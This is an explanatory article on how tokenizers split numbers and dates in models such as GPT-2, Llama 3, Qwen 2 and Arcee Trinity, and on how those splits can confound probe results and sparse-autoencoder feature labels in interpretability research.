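# Tokenization artifacts as confounds in interpretability findings about numbers and dates

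## What does a model see when it reads a number or a date?

Before a large language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. The model works on these tokens rather than on individual characters. Depending on the tokenizer, the year 1999 may become one token, two or four, and the cuts often don't match the boundaries between tens and hundreds or between months and days. A tokenization artifact is a pattern inside a model that comes from these cuts rather than from what the number or date means.

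Such artifacts can mislead interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the activity inside a model represents. Suppose a researcher studying Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models finds a unit that becomes active on 1991, 1994 and 1999. The unit may represent the 1990s, or it may only track the token 199, because Llama 3's tokenizer splits each of those years into 199 and a final digit. If it tracks the token, it will also respond to a price of 199 dollars. Activity on the years alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, and how often published labels such as "the 1990s" are wrong is an open question.

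### From text to tokens

A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a run of digits. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which becomes "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!", with each space attached to the word after it. Every token has an identification number, which the model uses to look up a learned vector called the token's embedding. This vector is the model's only initial information about the token.

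A token's identification number does not encode the value of the number the token represents. The blogger nostalgebraist reports in *bpe blues +* that in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the token for 4 with a space in front is number 604 and the one for 79 is number 9225. If the model represents 79 as larger than 4, it learned that from the texts in which the two tokens occur.

Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method that Singh and Strouse (2024) describe step by step in *Tokenization counts*. The procedure starts from single characters (strictly, bytes). It counts all neighbouring pairs in a large body of text, turns the most frequent pair into a new token, replaces that pair throughout, and counts again, until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose beforehand (about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 and 128,000 for Llama 3). A corpus full of recent dates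 might yield 19 early on, then 199, then 1999. The procedure chooses merges only by frequency, so a number gets its own token if it is common enough. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

Before any merging starts, tokenizers also use a pattern to split the text into chunks, and no merge can cross from one chunk to the next. This pattern largely determines how a number is split. GPT-2's pattern puts a whole run of digits in one chunk, together with a space in front of it. The one in Qwen 2, a family of open models from Alibaba, takes one digit at a time. Llama 3's takes up to three, starting from the left. docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, the source code of an independent rewrite of OpenAI's tokenizer software, lists these patterns together. For digits, Qwen 2 uses `\p{N}` (one numeral) and Llama 3 uses `\p{N}{1,3}` (one to three).

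### Four ways to cut a number

GPT-2's tokenizer doesn't limit how many digits a token can contain, so the numbers that have their own tokens are those that were common in its training text. *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023) finds that 916 of the first 10,000 integers have their own token, including every integer up to 521 and every year from 1930 to 2020. The others are split differently from one number to the next: 2249 becomes 2 and 249, 2250 becomes 22 and 50, and 2251 becomes 225 and 1.

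A leading space also changes how GPT-2 splits a number. Nostalgebraist tokenized the numerals from 0 to 9999 with a space in front, which is how they usually appear in a sentence. The first number to split is 362, into " 3" and "62", and 55% of three-digit numbers take two tokens. GPT-2 therefore encodes 362 as one token at the start of a line and as two in mid-sentence. Among four-digit numbers with a leading space, 2.0% take one token, 95.7% take two and 2.4% take three. Many of the single-token cases are recent years or round numbers, so a unit that responds to "four digits in one token" would look much like a unit that responds to years.

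In their survey of how models tokenize numbers, Singh and Strouse put GPT-3, GPT-J, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and the first OLMo (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) in this irregular group.

The simplest remedy is single-digit tokenization, where every digit is its own token and 2164 always becomes 2, 1, 6, 4. Singh and Strouse list Google's PaLM, Llama 1 and 2 and the 2023 Mistral model under this scheme. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, add Qwen 2 and Google's Gemma 2, and *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports nearly the same for Qwen3. The splits are regular, but a number's token count now equals its digit count, so anything in the model that tracks token count will also roughly track the number's size.

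GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. Their tokenizers split longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left, and any leftover digits form the last token. For example, 2164 becomes 216 and 4, as *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024) shows. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) describes the same number vocabulary in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family.

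This scheme is consistent, but a token's value depends on the length of the whole number. In a number of *n* digits, with *n* at least three, the first token is worth its face value times 10^(*n* − 3), so 123 stands for 1,230,000 in 1234567 and for 12,300,000 in 12345678. The position of the thousands digit within a token also varies. The second token is 456 in 1234567, 12345678 and 123456789, but the thousands digit is the 4 in the first number, the 5 in the second and the 6 in the third.

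Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, encountered this problem when building a calculator module into Llama 3.1 8B. The module reads the digits of a sum from the model's activations after an early layer and computes the answer exactly. The fourth digit from the left always falls in the second token, but the token that holds a given digit counted from the right depends on the number's length, which the module would have to get from elsewhere in the text. When they aligned digits from the right, as people do on paper, training often failed to converge or to beat ordinary fine-tuning, and aligning them from the left solved the problem.

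Arcee AI's Trinity models cut from the other end. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a tokenizer that first separates each run of digits from the text around it, then peels off one or two leading digits if the length requires it, and chops the rest into threes. The number 1234567 becomes 1, 234 and 567, just as a writer would place the commas. They adopted the rule because Singh and Strouse had found that models add more accurately when the cuts line up with place value. (Their first version, a single search pattern, took minutes on documents with very long digit strings, so they replaced it with three simpler steps.)

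Even with right alignment, the model processes the leading 1 of 1234567 before any later token shows whether it means a million or a thousand. The rule does guarantee that a token's multiplier is a power of a thousand and that the thousands digit comes last in its token. It is counterproductive for decimals, because place value after the decimal point runs from the left. Llama 3 therefore keeps 3.1415 aligned by splitting it into 3, a point, 141 and 5, while Trinity's rule gives 3, a point, 1 and 415.

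### Which model uses which scheme

Developers change how they tokenize numbers between versions, so a model's family name doesn't reliably indicate its scheme. Llama switched from single digits to groups of three with its third generation. DeepSeek did the same between V2, which Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* describes as single-digit, and V3, for which docs.rs gives the up-to-three pattern. OLMo began with irregular merges, but *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* finds mostly three-digit groups in OLMo 3. For an open-weight model, anyone can check the scheme in the tokenizer file, which is the only safe source for a new release.

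OpenAI discloses more about its tokenizers than Anthropic does. It keeps its main models' parameters private but publishes their tokenizers, and docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.7.1* maps everything from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 to one public vocabulary, which gpt-oss also uses apart from special control tokens. *Secret Tokens, Secret Trouble* reports that Anthropic's public tokenizer code covers Claude 2 and carries a warning that it is inaccurate for Claude 3. Hugging Face repeats a rumour, marked with a question mark, that Claude groups digits from the right. Anthropic publishes interpretability studies of its own Claude models, but outside readers cannot see how those models split numbers.

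Authors seldom mention the tokenization scheme, even when it is public. Baeumel and colleagues reviewed 120 conference papers on numeric reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Only 11 reported how their models split numbers, and 83 compared models with single-digit and multi-digit schemes without noting the difference. Six could not be classified because the tokenizers were closed or undisclosed.

### The same strings under each scheme

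In the table below, a slash marks a cut and ␣ marks a space. Parentheses enclose a run that GPT-2's merge list may or may not cut further, depending on the run. The columns for Qwen 2, Llama 3 and gpt-oss follow from the patterns in the docs.rs code, and the Trinity column follows from the rule that Sirovatka and colleagues state. The GPT-2 column combines that model's pattern with the single-token integers in *Integer tokenization is insane*. Gemma 2 cuts digits the same way as Qwen 2.

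| String | GPT-2 | Qwen 2 | Llama 3, gpt-oss | Arcee Trinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1234567 | (1234567) | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 / 6 / 7 | 123 / 456 / 7 | 1 / 234 / 567 |
| 2024 | (2024), at least two tokens | 2 / 0 / 2 / 4 | 202 / 4 | 2 / 024 |
| 20240315 | (20240315) | 2 / 0 / 2 / 4 / 0 / 3 / 1 / 5 | 202 / 403 / 15 | 20 / 240 / 315 |
| 2024-03-15 | (2024) / - / (03) / - / 15 | 2 / 0 / 2 / 4 / - / 0 / 3 / - / 1 / 5 | 202 / 4 / - / 03 / - / 15 | 2 / 024 / - / 03 / - / 15 |
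| 9.11 | 9 / . / 11 | 9 / . / 1 / 1 | 9 / . / 11 | 9 / . / 11 |
| 1999 | 1999 | 1 / 9 / 9 / 9 | 199 / 9 | 1 / 999 |
| ␣1999 | (␣1999) | ␣ / 1 / 9 / 9 / 9 | ␣ / 199 / 9 | ␣ / 1 / 999 |

Neither kind of three-digit grouping splits an eight-digit date into year, month and day. Llama 3 splits 20240315 into 202, 403 and 15, so 403 joins the last digit of the year to the month. Trinity splits it into 20, 240 and 315, so 240 takes two digits from the year and one from the month, and 315 combines the rest of the month with the day. With hyphens, the month and day become separate tokens, but the year is still split in two.

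Irregular merges sometimes split a date better by chance. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) compares how tokenizers split 10271606, meaning 27 October 1606. OLMo's tokenizer produces 10, 27, 16 and 06, which keeps the month and day whole. Llama 3's produces 102, 716 and 06. The paper's date fragmentation ratio measures how far a split departs from the calendar fields.

The 9.11 row shows the effect of punctuation. The point is a separate token in every tokenizer in the table, and in all but Qwen 2 the digits after it form the token 11, the same token as in "11 apples". Dutulescu and colleagues cite the well-known error in which models rank 9.11 above 9.9. Comparing the final tokens, 11 and 9, would produce this error, but the tokenization alone does not prove that models make it this way.

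The last two rows matter when collecting examples. GPT-2's pattern keeps a leading space with the digits, so the first embedding for the same year can differ between the start of a line and mid-sentence. The newer patterns separate the space from the digits, so the digit tokens are the same in both positions.

### What researchers look at inside the model

Llama 3 splits 1999 into two tokens, 199 and 9. At each token's position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. At the first position, the vector starts as the embedding of 199. Information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so nothing at that position can depend on whether a 9 follows. The vector there is identical for "in 1999" and "in 199 BC" if the preceding text is the same. At the second position, the vector starts as the embedding of 9, and the attention layers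 can then copy in information about the 199 before it. A representation of the whole year can therefore exist only from the second token onwards.

A feature is a direction in this space of vectors, or a single unit, that researchers take to represent some property of the input, such as "a year in the 1990s". A feature's strength at a token is how far the token's vector extends in that direction. The label is a human interpretation, which researchers usually base on the passages where the feature is strongest.

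Researchers find many features at once with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector *x* as a short sum:

*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *b* is a constant vector, the *d*'s are directions from a large learned dictionary, and the *a*'s are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. Training rewards the network for an accurate copy that uses few directions. On the second token of 1999, the active directions might include one for "the digit 9", one for "final piece of a number" and one for "the 1990s". The training objective does not favour the 1990s direction over the other two.

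To build a probe for a chosen property, such as the year, a researcher records the vector at the final token of many different years, then trains a small regression or classifier to predict the year from it. If the probe predicts about 1999 for a 1999 vector that was not in its training data, the year can be decoded from the vector. Baeumel and colleagues used probes on small models trained to add three-digit numbers, testing whether the digits 5, 7 and 8 could already be decoded at the equals sign of 347 + 231. They point out that a probe measures what can be decoded, which the model may not use.

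To test whether a model uses the information in an activation, researchers change the activation and observe the output, a method called causal intervention. For example, they can run Llama 3 on the prompt "The year after 1999 is" and replace the vector at the year's second token with one recorded from the same prompt about 1989. Both years end in the token 9, so the two vectors started from the same embedding. If the answer changes from 2000 to 1990, the vector at that 9 carried information about the decade and the model used it. If the answer stays at 2000, the result is harder to interpret, because later layers can still retrieve 199 from the unchanged previous position.

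## When is a tokenizer effect a confound, and when is it part of the mechanism?

Suppose that putting the vector from 1989 into the prompt about 1999 changes the model's answer to 1990. This could happen whether the vector represented the 1980s or only held a copy of the token 198 that an attention layer fetched from the previous position.

In this setting, a confound is an explanation in terms of tokens that predicts the same evidence as the claim about a concept. Whether an explanation is a confound therefore depends on the evidence collected so far. If researchers have tested a "1990s" feature only on years, the token 199 is a confound. It stops being one once they also test the feature on prices containing that token, because the two explanations predict different results there.

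Sometimes another explanation fits a model's behavior better than the token explanation does. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* tested whether surface cues could account for models' answers when they compare two quantities. The cues were the difference between the first digits and the difference between the digit counts (−8 and 3 for the pair 12.300 and 9.5). On what the paper calls boundary examples, predictions from these cues reached an R² (the share of variation explained) of at most 0.186, while predictions from the logarithms of the numbers and units reached 0.749.

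Other results are mixed. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of pairs of numbers. Both numerical distance and edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one string into the other, influenced the ratings. A string like 911 can be a quantity or a telephone number, so it can be useful for a model to represent both its value and its characters.

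### Four routes from tokens to a misleading result

Tokenization confounds a finding most directly through token identity, when a unit responds to one token regardless of its meaning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that a standard selection method had picked out as "reasoning" features. They inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

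Probes can exploit token identity too, by memorizing which answer goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model. They assigned every word a random part of speech and retrained the probe on these labels, which it could learn only by memorizing words. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, so memorization could explain much less of its success. They call the gap between the two scores selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, still presents it as the way to check a probe.

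Testing a probe on unseen numbers doesn't remove the problem. If a Llama 3 probe is trained on 1986 and 1988 but not 1987, it has still been trained on the token 198, which all three years share. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, kept every word in its test set out of the training set. The equivalent for years in Llama 3 would be to hold out whole decades.

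Tokenization can also affect results through token count and position. Longer numbers tend to take more tokens, so token count is easy to confuse with digit count. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the distances between the vectors for the numbers from 4 to 20 in six models. In all six, numbers on opposite sides of 10 were further apart than the difference between their logarithms predicted, and there was no such jump at 15. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 switch from one token to two at 10, which could explain the jump, but Llama 3 uses one token each for 9 and 10 and showed it too. Crossing 10 explained an extra 5% of the variance in distances in Llama 3 Instruct, the lowest of the six models, and 17% in Gemma 2.

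The jump was much stronger at 100. Llama 3 has a token for each number up to 999, so its token count stays at one there, although Cacioli writes at one point that the count changes for every tokenizer in the study. The token for 100 does not show that the number has three digits, so Llama 3 must have learned the difference from how texts use these numbers. Extra tokens may strengthen the jump but cannot be its only cause.

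Then there is frequency. In a second study, *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers in web text and found that the frequency of a number *n* falls roughly as *n*^(−0.77). In logarithms:

log(frequency) ≈ constant − 0.77 × log(*n*)

This relationship is a straight line, so a direction that encodes token frequency would also appear to encode log magnitude. To separate the two, Cacioli matched 26 numbers with 26 nouns of similar frequency. If frequency determined the distances between vectors, the nouns should also have lined up by frequency. Their distances correlated with meaning at 0.41 to 0.66 but with frequency at only 0.04 to 0.17. This is evidence against frequency as the main source of the number pattern, though nouns differ in so many ways that a small frequency effect would be hard to see. Frequency can still produce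 other patterns. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that raw counts of number tokens, without any model, already show the periodic peaks that researchers have found in number embeddings.

Finally, a result may reflect how much the model has to output in one step. For 347 + 231, Llama 3 must produce 578 as a single token, while Gemma 2 only has to produce the 5 first. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) decoded all three result digits from Llama 3's activations as it began its answer, but only the first with high accuracy from Gemma's and Mistral's. Someone who studied only Llama 3 might conclude that language models plan several digits ahead, when Llama 3 has to produce those digits together because of its tokenizer.

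### How well does one token predict the year?

Take the hundred years from 1950 to 2049, each equally often. Llama 3's first token runs from 195 to 204 and gives the decade. Someone who sees only this token does best to guess the middle of the decade, for example 2024.5 for 202. The quality of such guesses is

R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the years)

The variance of *N* consecutive whole numbers is (*N*² − 1)/12. For a hundred years, the variance is 9,999/12 = 833.25. Within one decade it is 99/12 = 8.25, which is also the average squared error of the guesses. So R² is 1 − 8.25/833.25 = 0.990, and the typical error is about 2.9 years.

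A linear probe can carry out this lookup without relying on any order among the decades. Its inputs are ten different embeddings with 4,096 dimensions (the size in Llama 3 8B). If the ten vectors are linearly independent, some linear function maps them to any ten values, including the mid-decade years. Cacioli had the same problem when fitting a probe to 26 numbers in 4,096 dimensions. R² was 1.0 at every layer, so it was useless for choosing between layers.

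A tokenizer that split years into pairs of digits would give 19 or 20 as the first token, which identifies only the century. Each token would cover fifty years, with a within-token variance of 2,499/12 = 208.25, and R² would fall to 0.750. The same probe could therefore give an R² of 0.99 on one model and 0.75 on another, even if neither model represented years at all.

Splitting years into single-digit tokens does not prevent the confound. Between 1950 and 2049, the tens digits 5 to 9 occur only in the 1900s and 0 to 4 only in the 2000s, so the third token alone identifies the decade, and the lookup again scores 0.990.

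Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) used a probe of this kind in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They fitted a linear readout of the year over 1990 to 2024 in models with different tokenizers, and used its R² to measure how linearly each model represents time. In languages with plenty of training text, this R² was the best predictor of accuracy on date and time problems. However, a lookup that guessed the year from the decade alone would score 0.928, because its average squared error would be 7.36 against a variance of 102 over those 35 years. Guessing from the century would score 0.613. Bhatia and colleagues included date fragmentation as a competing predictor of accuracy, but that does not remove the lookup's contribution to R². A score is therefore informative only to the extent that it exceeds the baseline for the model's tokenizer.

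### How well does token count predict size?

If we now draw numbers between 1 and a million log-uniformly, so that each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) is equally likely, their base-10 logarithms are spread evenly from 0 to 6. The variance of an even spread of width *w* is *w*²/12, which here is 36/12 = 3.

Under single-digit tokenization, the token count equals the digit count, so knowing it narrows the number's base-10 logarithm to an interval of width 1. The variance within that interval is 1/12, compared with a total variance of 3, so R² = 1 − (1/12)/3 = 0.972. With three-digit groups, numbers up to 999 take one token and the rest take two. Each token count leaves an interval of width 3, with variance 9/12 = 0.75, so R² = 1 − 0.75/3 = 0.750.

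| Property | What the tokens reveal | Variance left | Total variance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year, 1950 to 2049 | Decade (195 to 204) | 8.25 | 833.25 | 0.990 |
| Year, 1950 to 2049 | Century (19 or 20) | 208.25 | 833.25 | 0.750 |
| Year, 1950 to 2049 | Last digit only | 825 | 833.25 | 0.010 |
| Log size, 1 to a million | Token count, single digits | 0.083 | 3 | 0.972 |
| Log size, 1 to a million | Token count, groups of three | 0.75 | 3 | 0.750 |

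If tokens divide an evenly spread property into *k* intervals of equal width, R² is about 1 − 1/*k*². Two intervals give 0.75, which is why that figure appears twice, and ten give 0.99. A wide range of test values therefore makes a high R² easy to get.

Whether token count is a confound depends just as much on which numbers a study uses. If they all have six digits, token count can't explain differences between them. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) instead sorted numbers into logarithmically spaced groups to look for a mental number line, and in that design digit count rises with size.

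In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained linear probes to read a number's log magnitude from its last token. In Mistral 7B, R² exceeded 0.998 on a mixture of ordinary and scientific notation. That is higher than token count alone would give in the example above, but token count and the first digit together would reach 0.999 there. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals scored 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation scored 0.34 on ordinary decimals. Yuchi and colleagues attribute these lower scores to the narrow training data, and the probe trained on both notations does show that one direction can serve for both. On numbers from real scientific papers, though, R² was only 0.51. The model seems to hold a rough magnitude, much less precise than one would expect from an R² of 0.998.

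Cacioli's work on Weber's law offers better evidence against token count as the explanation. Llama 3 encodes 25 of the study's 26 numbers as single tokens, so token count barely varies, yet the distances between their vectors still followed the numbers' logarithms. Log magnitude explained 55% to 63% of the variance in distances, while digit count explained 8% to 15%.

### Why the position of the probe matters

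In Llama 3, the last token of 2024 is 4, the same as in 1954. Looking up the year from that token alone scores only 0.010. If a probe at this position does better, attention must have brought information from earlier tokens.

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) used the vector at a number's last token in a small Llama 3 model to recover the token before it with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back.

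A linear probe can recover the year perfectly at the last token even if the model never combines the year's tokens. If 2024 is split into 202 and 4, the activation there may hold the 4 and a copy of the 202 separately, and the probe can combine them itself by computing 10 × 202 + 4.

A vector read after the number also reflects how the model will output it. *Number Representations in LLMs* took its vectors at the end of a prompt, for example at an equals sign, and kept only the cases where the model then repeated the number. A vector at that point has to support predicting the first output token, which holds up to three digits in Llama 3 and one in Gemma 2.

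### Three possible verdicts

According to Ma and colleagues, a genuine reasoning feature should be active on reasoning, stay inactive on other text that merely contains words typical of reasoning, and stay active when the reasoning is paraphrased. By the same criteria, a feature labeled "the 1990s" should be active on 1994 and "nineteen ninety-four" but not on 199 dollars.

If the feature also activates on "199 dollars" but not on a year written in words, it is a token detector that responds to particular tokens regardless of their meaning in context.

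A finding can also be tokenizer-dependent, meaning that it is true of the model but holds only under the way that model splits numbers into tokens. For example, Llama 3 does prepare three result digits at once, but Gemma does not.

A finding is robust to segmentation if it holds when the same number or date is split into different tokens. The most direct test is to change the split within one model. Comparing models with different tokenizers is easier but gives weaker evidence, because the models also differ in training data and architecture. Levy and Geva (2024) compared models in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They added Mistral 7B to their study of Llama because Mistral has one token per digit, and reported digit-by-digit representations in both.

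Many published claims fit none of the three yet, because nobody has run a test that could tell them apart.

### Is a mechanism less real if the tokenizer shaped it?

Tokenization is arguably part of the model rather than noise. Llama 3 always receives the year 1994 as the tokens 199 and 4. If a unit that detects 199 helps the model answer questions about the 1990s, that unit is part of the mechanism, and an accurate account of the model has to include it. Experiments support this view. When Baeumel and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how numbers were tokenized, the grouping of the output digits changed which digits a probe could find inside the model.

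The objection is right about the mechanism, but the label is wrong, and so is what people infer from it. Someone who trusted the label "the 1990s" and used the unit to find passages about that decade would collect prices and miss every mention of "the nineties". They might also expect other models to have a similar unit, but Gemma 2 has no "199" token for such a unit to detect.

The seriousness of the error depends on the text. In a collection of history books, 199 at the start of a number nearly always belongs to a year, so the wrong label would do little harm, but in shop catalogues it would constantly be wrong. Baeumel and colleagues recommend qualifying claims about how a model represents structured outputs by the tokenization it was trained with. An accurate label for the unit in Llama 3 would be "the token 199, usually the start of a year in the 1990s".

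## How many dictionary features are really token detectors?

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, shows two different labels for feature 7689 in the first of the dictionaries that Joseph Bloom trained on GPT-2 small. GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled the feature "numbers that end in '33'", and GPT-4o mini labeled it "sequences of numerical values or identifiers".

The second label cannot be right, because Bloom trained this dictionary on the residual stream before GPT-2's first attention layer, where no information has yet passed between tokens. A vector there depends only on the token and its position in the text, so no feature can detect a sequence. The first label is closer but still inaccurate. The year 1933 ends in 33, but GPT-2 has a separate token for it with its own embedding. When 33 is the last piece of a longer number, its vector is the same as for 33 alone at that position.

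Neuronpedia also lists the output tokens that the feature's direction promotes most: 33 with and without a leading space, followed by others including 333, 34 and 337. So the feature probably responds to the token 33 and, more weakly, to tokens with similar embeddings.

For Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries alone, estimates of the share of features that are token detectors range from about 0.1% to almost 70%, depending on the definition.

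### Why common tokens fill a dictionary

Tokenizer effects appeared early in work on SAEs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer transformer. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three: one for single digits in such strings, one for everything except single digits, and one that responded to only some of the strings. The split between letters and digits came from the tokenizer. If a tokenizer usually merges neighbouring digits, a lone digit is probably followed by a letter, so treating lone digits separately helps the model predict the next token.

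In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) proposed a more general reason why tokens dominate. Training an SAE minimizes its average error over a large sample of activation vectors, so the vectors that recur most often count most. In OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, many short token sequences are over a million times more common than an arbitrary sequence of the same length. The vectors also depend heavily on the last few tokens. Running GPT-2 small on only the last three tokens generally gives a good approximation of the vector it produces from the whole text. An SAE can therefore remove much of its error by memorizing common tokens and pairs.

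Their measurements fit this account. In layers 5, 8 and 11, Bloom's SAEs reconstructed single tokens more accurately when those tokens were more common in OpenWebText. The effect was weaker for token pairs.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar bias in artificial data. The researchers generated vectors from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered directions were almost entirely the most frequent ones. If the same holds for numbers, a dictionary is more likely to have a feature for a common string such as 2020 than for a rarely used property that many different numbers share.

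### Feeding the model one token at a time

Dooms and Wilhelm looked for features tied to tokens by giving GPT-2 small a beginning-of-text marker followed by a single token. They did this for every token in the vocabulary and recorded which features became strongly active. A feature that responds to only a few tokens probably helps reconstruct those tokens. They estimate that 35% to 45% of features in Bloom's dictionaries reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs.

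They also checked whether a feature's responses to isolated tokens predict what it does in ordinary text. In layer 8, 76% of features responded to at least one token on its own. For 39% of those features, the token with the strongest response was also the one that activated the feature most in ordinary text. For 66%, the token that activated the feature most in ordinary text was among those it responded to in isolation. These groups make up about 30% and 50% of all features in the layer.

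Dooms and Wilhelm also read through the first 21 features of the layer 8 dictionary and classed 18 of them wholly or partly as responses to single tokens or pairs, such as "told", "example" and "recipe" or "recipes". Three of the 18 involved numerals: a general "numbers" feature, one for numerals in brackets, and one for the "s" in expressions like "20s". Another covered the words "weeks", "months" and "years".

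This test has a weakness that matters especially for years. Recent years are single tokens in GPT-2, so a genuine "1990s" feature should respond to 1994 even without context, and the test would wrongly count it as token reconstruction. Llama 3 splits years, which makes the opposite error possible. A feature that only detects 199 followed by 4 would not respond to either token alone, so it would seem to depend on context.

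A token-based feature can also have a correct label. The "numbers" feature responds to a collection of number tokens, so its label fits. The label would mislead only readers who took it to mean that the feature represents how large the numbers are.

### Moving token information into a table

Dooms and Wilhelm then changed the SAE so that its features would no longer have to reconstruct tokens. They added a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. In the notation used earlier for SAEs, the reconstruction becomes

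*x* ≈ *b* + *t* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*d*ₘ

where *t* is the table's vector for the current token. At the token 33, the table supplies whatever is common to all occurrences of 33, and the features only have to describe what the context adds. Training starts from the vectors that the model produces when it reads each token alone, scaled by half.

In these "tokenized" SAEs, fewer than 5% of features responded to any single token. Some drop was to be expected, because the table takes over the information that the test measures. The SAEs also matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. Some of the features Dooms and Wilhelm picked out as interesting combine numbers with their surroundings, such as one for the colon in a time of day and one for amounts after a currency sign.

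To see whether the features had become more meaningful, Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 from each of five SAEs without knowing which SAE they came from. They scored complexity from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). Adding the table raised the average from 1.1 to 2.9 for one SAE design and from 1.7 to 3.0 for another. Bloom's SAE, which has no table, scored 2.5, so the table is not the only way to get more complex features. Dooms and Wilhelm call these ratings preliminary because the sample is so small.

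The table also has a drawback. A longer forum version of *Tokenized SAEs* reports that 10% to 50% of the features in the GPT-2 dictionaries with the table were dead, meaning they were hardly ever active. Ordinary SAEs generally had fewer dead features, in some cases half as many.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from GPT-2 small, and token identity may matter less in larger models and deeper layers. Dooms and Wilhelm report that it remains prominent in Gemma 2B, a larger Google model. They compared the vector at the end of each prompt with the vectors for each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens read alone. More than 20% of the time, the closest match was the prompt's own last token or a near-identical one. This shows that token information survives in larger models, but it doesn't measure what share of features is devoted to that information.

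### A stricter definition gives a much lower rate

Two 2026 papers count only features that respond to one word and its variants. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* covers 3.5 million features in five models. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues) covers 3.9 million in six. The papers share so many figures that they probably draw on the same analysis, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

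Cho and colleagues take the 20 tokens that activate a feature most and apply three rules. First, the second-highest activation must be at least 30% lower than the highest. Second, at least 60% of the 20 tokens must be the same word or its variants. Third, the token must begin a word, which they identify by its leading space.

Only 364 features in all twelve GPT-2 dictionaries pass. Cho and colleagues report this as 1.48% because they divide the total from all twelve layers by the number of features in one layer. As a share of all 294,912 features, it is 0.12%. The next table compares this share with the other estimates for GPT-2 small, with Cho and colleagues' counts divided by the number of features in all twelve layers.

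| What counts as a token feature | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructs a common pair of tokens | Dooms and Wilhelm | almost 70% |
| Reconstructs a common single token | Dooms and Wilhelm | 35% to 45% |
| One word dominates, looser thresholds, fragments allowed | Cho and colleagues | 2.4% |
| One word dominates, standard thresholds, fragments allowed | Cho and colleagues | 1.4% |
| One word dominates, standard thresholds, whole words only | Cho and colleagues | 0.12% |

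The strict definition misses many features that a reader would call token detectors. In layer 8, Cho and colleagues count one single-token feature among 24,576, but Dooms and Wilhelm found several among the first 21. A feature that responds equally to "recipe" and "recipes" fails the first rule because its two highest activations are equal.

The rule about whole words causes a more serious problem for numbers. In Llama 3 and Gemma 2, number tokens never have a space attached, so no number token can pass. In GPT-2, the rule excludes the later pieces of split numbers, such as the 62 in 362. We can therefore learn little about number features from a count based on these rules.

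### Layers and SAE families

In GPT-2, 331 of the 364 single-token features (91%) come from layer 0. Bloom trained the layer 0 dictionary at a point before any attention, which partly explains this concentration. Cho and colleagues found no such concentration in Gemma 2 2B, where layer 0 held about 3% of the single-token features. For that model they used a second detection method, which identifies features whose directions closely match one token's embedding.

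Both papers report a 46-fold difference between two public SAE families, Gemma Scope (from Google DeepMind) and Llama Scope (for models based on Llama 3.1 8B). *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* reports the difference at layer 0, while Cho and colleagues report it for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B as a whole.

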